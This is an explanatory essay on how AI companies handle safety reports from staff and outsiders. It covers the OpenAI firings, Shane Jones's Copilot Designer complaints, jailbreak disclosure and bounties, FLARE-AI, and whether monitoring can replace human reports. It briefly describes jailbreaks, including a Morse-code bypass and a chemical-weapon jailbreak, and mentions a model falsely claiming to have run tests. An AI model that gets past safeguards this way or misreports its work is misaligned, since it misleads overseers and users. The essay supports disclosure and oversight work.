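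In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter covers. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The company declined to debate the details, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. According to KJZZ, an OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including the request for clear rules.

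None of these changes sets a deadline for telling employees what happened to their concerns. OpenAI listed nine posts on its *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November, and none has a title about how the company handles staff concerns.

### Whether unanswered concerns move outside

An employee who gets no useful response can drop her concern, keep raising it or take it elsewhere. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had warned leaders and the board about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Different people may have raised the concern at different times, so this does not show that individuals kept reporting it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show it is "identifying risks and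 responding decisively".

Some public warnings did not begin as unanswered reports. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI model releases, quit and published an essay in The Atlantic in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. His complaint is about the company's culture rather than a particular report that managers ignored. The three fired researchers had raised concerns internally and got at least some hearing. Mikita Balesni, for example, discussed a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible with a board member and a senior executive. The three researchers published their letter after OpenAI fired them, so lack of a response alone does not explain why they went public.

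By late November, worried staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were talking to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be made public safely. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety.

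OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Believing that executives are out of touch is close to believing that speaking up is futile, but Mills does not report that these employees had raised concerns and heard nothing. The sources also described lively debates inside the companies. The article is therefore better evidence that staff are worried than that they have given up on raising concerns internally.

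Reporting outside the company may look more effective than it is. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for another round of internal security work. It may have planned this already, but an employee could conclude that a journalist's call gets a faster response than an email to an executive. OpenAI also disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers. Under the earlier rule, an employee compares p for each channel, so she may stop reporting internally while becoming more willing to speak elsewhere.

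Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has a stake in the dispute. Less than two months after the firings, Mills still found plenty of people willing to talk, but an employer may struggle to trace an anonymous conversation with a journalist. The firings could therefore discourage staff from speaking to auditors under their own names while doing little to stop leaks. That would be bad for safety, because a journalist can publicise a problem but usually cannot inspect the company's systems.

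No public data show whether the number of concerns employees raise inside OpenAI has fallen. It may have risen since July, as it did at Boeing after the door-plug accident. Public warnings cannot answer this question, because they don't include the concerns that people drop. If 100 employees gave up on internal reporting and five of them called a journalist, there could be many news stories even though the other 95 had stopped raising concerns altogether.

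In July, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, including 394 from OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. The letter shows that many people were worried, but not whether they had reported anything to their employer or stopped doing so.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain warnings from employees who never spoke to the press, along with any replies.

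## Reports about what a model did, and why they are hard to close

The two OpenAI employees worried about how the company monitored its models during tests. A report about something a model produced can be harder to settle, because the model may not do it again and the company may not agree that it was wrong. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, spent the winter of 2023–24 trying to get two companies to act on images he considered dangerous.

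### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones did not work on Copilot Designer but tested it for weaknesses in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). In early December 2023, he found what he believed was a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards. GeekWire dates his first reports, and *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) describes his later letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers.

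| Date | What Jones did | What he heard back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Told his managers, then filed a report in Microsoft's security incident system | Same day: no threat to Microsoft's network or accounts, try OpenAI's website, case closed |
| 9 December | Reported to OpenAI through its website | Nothing by 14 December |
| 14 December | Publicly asked OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 | His manager said Microsoft's lawyers wanted the post deleted, and no explanation followed |
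| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to members of Congress and his state's attorney general | Both companies responded through the press |
| 6 March | Wrote to the FTC and Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed receipt, and Microsoft had blocked some prompts by 8 March |

The first reply was fast and counts as closure as defined earlier, but the team had decided only that his report did not belong in a system for attacks on Microsoft's network. Nobody had yet decided anything about the images. A manager tracking how quickly the team closed cases would have counted this one as a success.

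Microsoft told GeekWire it had investigated and found that Jones's techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image generators. It also said it had advised him to use its internal channels and that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it got the report and reached the same conclusion. Jones replied that he had used the internal system and that nobody from Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns. If all of this is true, both companies acted on his report but left him to learn the result from a news site almost two months later. But he gave OpenAI only five days before going public, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive allows seven just to acknowledge a report.

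The companies' finding also does not settle Jones's March complaint to the FTC that Copilot Designer added harmful content to innocent requests. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. Getting such a picture does not require bypassing a filter, so Jones could be right about the product even if Microsoft is right about the technique he reported in December. According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, the news channel CNBC reproduced images like the ones he described.

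By 8 March, Microsoft had blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis) and was warning users that repeated violations could cost them access. Other prompts still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Neowin that it was continuously monitoring and strengthening its filters. Microsoft may have planned the changes before Jones wrote his letters. But he had spent three months raising the matter inside and outside the company, and the prompts stopped working within two days of national press coverage.

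Jones did not get most of what he asked for. Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but would not take the product off the market, according to CNBC's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Engineer Warns Company's AI Tool Creates Violent, Sexual Images, Ignores Copyrights*. He had also asked for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports about AI. AIWI found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board had acted on his requests.

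He kept reporting, however. OpenAI eventually met with him and later thanked him publicly for finding that GPT-4 would generate images it should have refused if users wrote their requests in Morse code. He still works at Microsoft. The public knows about the case because he persisted after the same-day closure on 1 December, and would not have heard about an engineer who accepted it.

In September 2025, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI reported that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. AIWI writes that xAI's own safety team had raised concerns about such material internally and that the company did not act on them. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

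### Channels for people outside the company

Jones was able to speak with the senior people responsible for Copilot Designer, but outsiders usually have only a form or an email address. Josh McDuffie, an artist who got Microsoft's image generator to depict politicians with mangled heads, said he had reported the problem for weeks without a response. When he submitted his prompt to Microsoft's AI bug bounty programme, the company rejected it because it was not a security vulnerability, according to The Decoder. Jones had run into the same restriction. Software companies built these channels for flaws that let an intruder into a system, and a model that produces a disturbing picture may be working as designed.

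Anthropic draws a similar line. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, commits the company to acknowledging reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days and making its best efforts to keep the reporter updated. The policy excludes both problems with what Anthropic's models say and attempts to make them misbehave. Anthropic welcomes reports of those at a separate email address but states no reply time, so someone who reports dangerous advice from a model can't expect an answer by a certain day. OpenAI's separate track for its own employees' AI safety concerns has the same weakness.

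*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens when people report jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, who works with AI safety researchers, emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request, and attached evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. He and Gleave, who runs a nonprofit that tests models for developers, also tried the feedback buttons in Google's products. Google neither acknowledged their reports nor gave them a way to track them.

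Having contacts at a developer does not guarantee that a reported problem will be resolved. Gleave knows people at several developers, and he finds that they listen but dispute how severe a problem is, set their own timetables for fixing it and do not promise to act.

These accounts come from two people who want developers to change their rules, and researchers who get prompt answers have less reason to write about the experience. But there is little other evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks, which would show whether their experience is typical.

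OpenAI and Anthropic also pay outsiders for certain jailbreaks, such as those that help with biological or chemical weapons. Payment gives people a reason to report even if they care little about the fix, and it shows that the developer accepted their finding. But participants must sign agreements not to discuss what they found, and Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even resolved problems without its consent. A participant may learn that her report led to a fix but be unable to tell anyone, so her success can't encourage others to report. Anthropic has been more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks using its Fable 5 model. It doesn't pay for these, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

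### Proposals for third-party reports

In 2025, Longpre and researchers from more than a dozen institutions proposed a system for outside reports in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises its three parts:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, along with rules for testing in good faith;
- legal protection for people who follow those rules, so that developers do not sue them or close their accounts;
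- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would keep a public record of known flaws and of what developers were doing about them.

The first two parts make reporting easier and less risky. The third comes closest to addressing futility, since a reporter could look up the flaw she reported and see whether anything had happened. Longpre complained that flaws tend either to be emailed to the developer, "never to be seen again", or to end up on social media, and that neither route ensures a fix.

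The researchers have since built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compares 12 existing reporting channels, which request between seven and 53 pieces of information. Only three allow anonymous reports. The main comparison covers what each channel accepts, what information it requests and whether it shares reports with others, but not whether the reporter gets an answer.

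FLARE-AI is a website where someone can describe a flaw once and send the report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. In July 2026, the website was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it increases reporting or speeds up triage.

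FLARE-AI lowers c, the effort term in the rule for when to report, but does little for p, the chance that the report leads to action. The website keeps no central copy of reports, so it cannot follow up on them, just as NASA cannot follow up on a report after returning the ID strip. If FLARE-AI succeeds, it could even lower p, because a report that used to reach one developer may now reach twelve, and each of them needs somebody to read it. The standard format may make up for some of this by helping developers group reports about the same flaw.

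### Why final answers are difficult

Suppose a developer has enough staff and wants to answer everyone. It would still struggle to close many reports about model behaviour.

The behaviour may not happen again when someone tests it. Image and text generators usually involve some randomness, and Jones himself said that the sexualised pictures appeared at random and only some of the time. If a prompt produces a harmful result with probability f, a tester who tries it n times misses the problem with probability

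(1 − f)^n

If, for example, a prompt produces a harmful image 2 percent of the time, a tester who tries it 50 times still has a 36 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need 149 clean attempts to rule out a 2 percent rate with 95 percent confidence. If customers enter the same prompt 10,000 times a day, they will get about 200 harmful images a day.

The tester may also be using a different product from the reporter. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter reached it, such as through a website or another company's software. Most channels have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box. Jones said that ChatGPT did not produce the same harmful images as Copilot Designer, although both used DALL-E 3, because each company had added its own safeguards. An OpenAI employee who tried his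 prompts in ChatGPT could have concluded in good faith that nothing was wrong.

Many reports may have the same cause, and it's often hard to tell which ones do. Complaints about demons in response to the prompt "pro choice" and sexualised women in response to "car accident" could come from two separate faults or from one general tendency to add shocking content. Blocking the first prompt closes the first complaint, but if there is a general tendency, it remains, and someone will soon report it under another prompt.

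Some fixes take months. A developer can block a prompt in an afternoon, but may have to retrain a model to stop it from claiming to have run tests it never ran. Google argues that it has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks partly because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Either may be right, depending on the flaw, but a slow fix is no reason to keep the reporter waiting for an answer. When a new model does behave better, the developer may not know whether the report contributed.

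The developer may also decide to leave the problem unfixed. Blocking the terms "pro choice" and "pro life" prevents some violent pictures, but it also stops people from illustrating an ordinary article about abortion. The developer has to weigh these effects, and the reporter may reasonably disagree with the decision. Closing the report then means telling her that the problem will remain, which she doesn't want to hear.

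Finally, a full explanation may be unsafe or create legal problems. Describing in detail how a new filter works can help people get around it. Lawyers may not want a record that the company knew about a danger and accepted it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record could help people who later sue for negligence. With child sexual abuse material, even holding the evidence may be a crime, so FLARE-AI sends those reporters to the authorities instead of accepting their reports. These risks can justify leaving out details, but they seldom justify hiding whether anything has changed.

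### Five outcomes and what they tell the reporter

A developer could handle most of these difficulties with a short list of outcomes, as long as each came with enough information for the reporter to judge it.

| Outcome | What the developer should add | What the reporter learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The version tested and how often the behaviour appeared | She was right about the behaviour, but nobody has decided what to do |
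| Duplicate | The status of the earlier report, and later its outcome | The developer knows about the problem and has not ignored hers |
| Mitigated in a named version | The version or date of the change | Something changed, and she can check it herself |
| Accepted with reasons | Why no change is planned, and who decided | Somebody weighed the problem, and she can challenge the reasons |
| Not reproduced | The version, the product and the number of attempts | What further evidence would help |

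The status "reproduced" should not close a report, because it is only a progress update. "Duplicate" should not close one either unless the reporter can follow the original report, which might never be answered. "Mitigated" is more accurate than "fixed", because a filter may catch most bad outputs while the model's tendency to produce them remains. A date will sometimes have to replace a version number, as when Microsoft blocked some prompts in March 2024 without announcing a new model.

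Jones could have received several of these outcomes at once. For the technique he reported in December, the answer might have been "not reproduced", with a list of the products Microsoft had tested. For "pro choice", it would have been "mitigated" by 8 March, and for his request to withdraw Copilot Designer, "accepted with reasons". He would then have seen that the companies' finding about their filters covered only the December technique, and could have concentrated on the pictures that innocent prompts still produced.

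The table deliberately omits "Passed to another company." A company that sells a product built on someone else's model can forward a report about it, but it should keep its own copy open until it has decided what to do with its own product. Microsoft treated Jones's report as OpenAI's problem because OpenAI had made the model. But by Jones's account, ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the images, so Microsoft could presumably have added similar safeguards without waiting for a new version of DALL-E.

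None of the experiments described earlier tested outcomes like these. The two outcomes that give the reporter bad news could still discourage her. "Not reproduced" could especially irritate a reporter who has a screenshot. Giving the number of attempts would at least show her that a person had tried.

Developers could also publish the outcomes of reports. Anthropic describes its system cards, the documents it releases with each new family of models, as covering capabilities, known limitations, safety tests and training. Every three to six months it also issues Risk Reports, which assess dangers and the measures against them. Neither description mentions what became of reports from staff or users. Someone who finds her problem among the known limitations learns that the company is aware of it, but not whether her report made any difference. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that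 AI developers publish the reports they receive. Incident reports that companies must file by law, such as those under California's SB 53, go to the authorities, and the person who first noticed the problem may never see them.

Each system card could include a page listing the behaviours that people had reported in earlier models, with the outcome for each. Fixes often arrive with a new model, so the system card would come out at a good time to describe them. Like NASA's newsletter, this would be collective feedback, and its effect on reporting would be just as uncertain.

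### When falling volume looks like progress

Answering everyone who sends a report takes staff. Jones told CNBC that the Copilot team was receiving more than 1,000 product feedback messages a day, according to an excerpt on the Genetic Literacy Project website. Most were probably not safety reports, but someone has to read them all to find the ones that were.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people each notice one problem with a model every month and report it. The team can answer 100 reports a month, chosen at random. People who get an answer keep reporting, while 30 percent of those who don't get one stop for good. If R is this month's volume, next month's is

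R − 0.3(R − 100)

| Month | Reports received | Reports answered | Share answered | Problems nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 170 | 100 | 59% | 30 |
| 3 | 149 | 100 | 67% | 51 |
| 4 | 134 | 100 | 74% | 66 |
| Long run | near 100 | 100 | near 100% | near 100 |

A manager's chart shows complaints falling by a third in three months and the share answered rising by half, but the model has not changed and the team is doing as much work as before. The team still answers half of the 200 problems that people notice each month. The other half gradually disappear from its records as people stop reporting them.

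In practice, the team would probably answer the reports it could reproduce quickly and leave the intermittent ones for later, rather than choose at random. If the 200 reports split evenly between the two kinds, the numbers in the table stay the same, but everyone who gives up had reported intermittent behaviour. In the long run, the team answers every report it gets and hears almost nothing about problems that appear only occasionally.

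New users can hide the losses completely. If 15 new people start reporting each month, volume settles at 150 and the share answered at 67 percent, so both lines on the chart go flat even though 15 people still give up every month.

Hiring more staff would help, and so would grouping duplicates. Suppose the 200 reports describe only 80 different problems. If the team can investigate 100 problems a month, and sending the same answer to several people takes almost no time, it can answer everybody from the first month. To do this, the team must recognise the duplicates, which is difficult for the reasons given above, and reply to everyone who reported the same problem.

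The team can also test for improvement without relying on reporters. It could rerun the prompts from old reports every month, with enough attempts to catch rare behaviour. If complaints drop by a third but the model still fails on the old prompts as often as before, the drop probably doesn't mean that the model is safer. However, this test covers only problems that somebody has already reported.

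### Whether automated monitoring can replace reports

An AI developer may be able to scan its model's outputs for all users. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories, can check far more outputs than any group of volunteers, and their findings don't depend on whether people think reporting is worthwhile. Flight-data monitoring gives airlines a similar advantage for the events their software can detect. By this argument, reporting fatigue matters less at an AI company than in a hospital, because the company has its own record of what happened.

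The argument for monitoring is strongest for deliberate misuse, because somebody who persuades a model to help with a weapon won't report it, and the developer may have no other way to find out. Monitoring also helps with reports people do make. A developer that keeps records of its model's outputs can search them for the behaviour a reporter describes and estimate how common it is, without having to reproduce it.

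But a monitor detects only what its designers thought to look for. Despite its safety filters, Copilot Designer showed people the pictures Jones complained about. An image that wrongly passes a filter triggers no alert, so the filter's records can't reveal the mistake. Similarly, safeguards that refused a request in English let it through in Morse code. A model's false claim to have run a test looks much like a true one, so a classifier that reads only the text would miss it, but an engineer who looked for the test results would notice they were missing.

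Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a model in settings its developers did not foresee. Their survey of reporting channels did not test this premise. Anthropic's July 2026 account of its monitoring lists both classifiers and several channels for human reports, which suggests that the company sees a use for both, but it does not give the number of problems each found. The 2026 warning from the two OpenAI employees is a more concrete example of a report that a monitor could not have supplied, because they were complaining that the monitoring was inadequate.

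Monitoring could make reporting fatigue worse if the same people handle both alerts and reports. Someone has to review each alert, and a team that can handle 100 cases a month may put alerts first because they arrive in a standard form and are easier to count. Reporters would then wait longer, even though they are the ones who notice whether anyone answers.

A developer could estimate how much its monitors miss by comparing what they find with what people report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monitors find 80 different problems in a month, people report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitors caught half of the problems that people reported. If they catch about half of all problems, the true total is around 160, and 60 of those are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some and seeing how many of them turn up in a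 second catch. People and monitors probably both tend to find the obvious problems, which would make the estimate too low.

The comparison depends on people still being willing to report. If half of them stop and the rest report the same mix of problems, 20 reports arrive, and 10 of them overlap with the monitors' list. The estimated total is still 160, but it is based on fewer reports. The developer knows about 90 problems instead of 100, and the missing ten are problems its monitors didn't catch.
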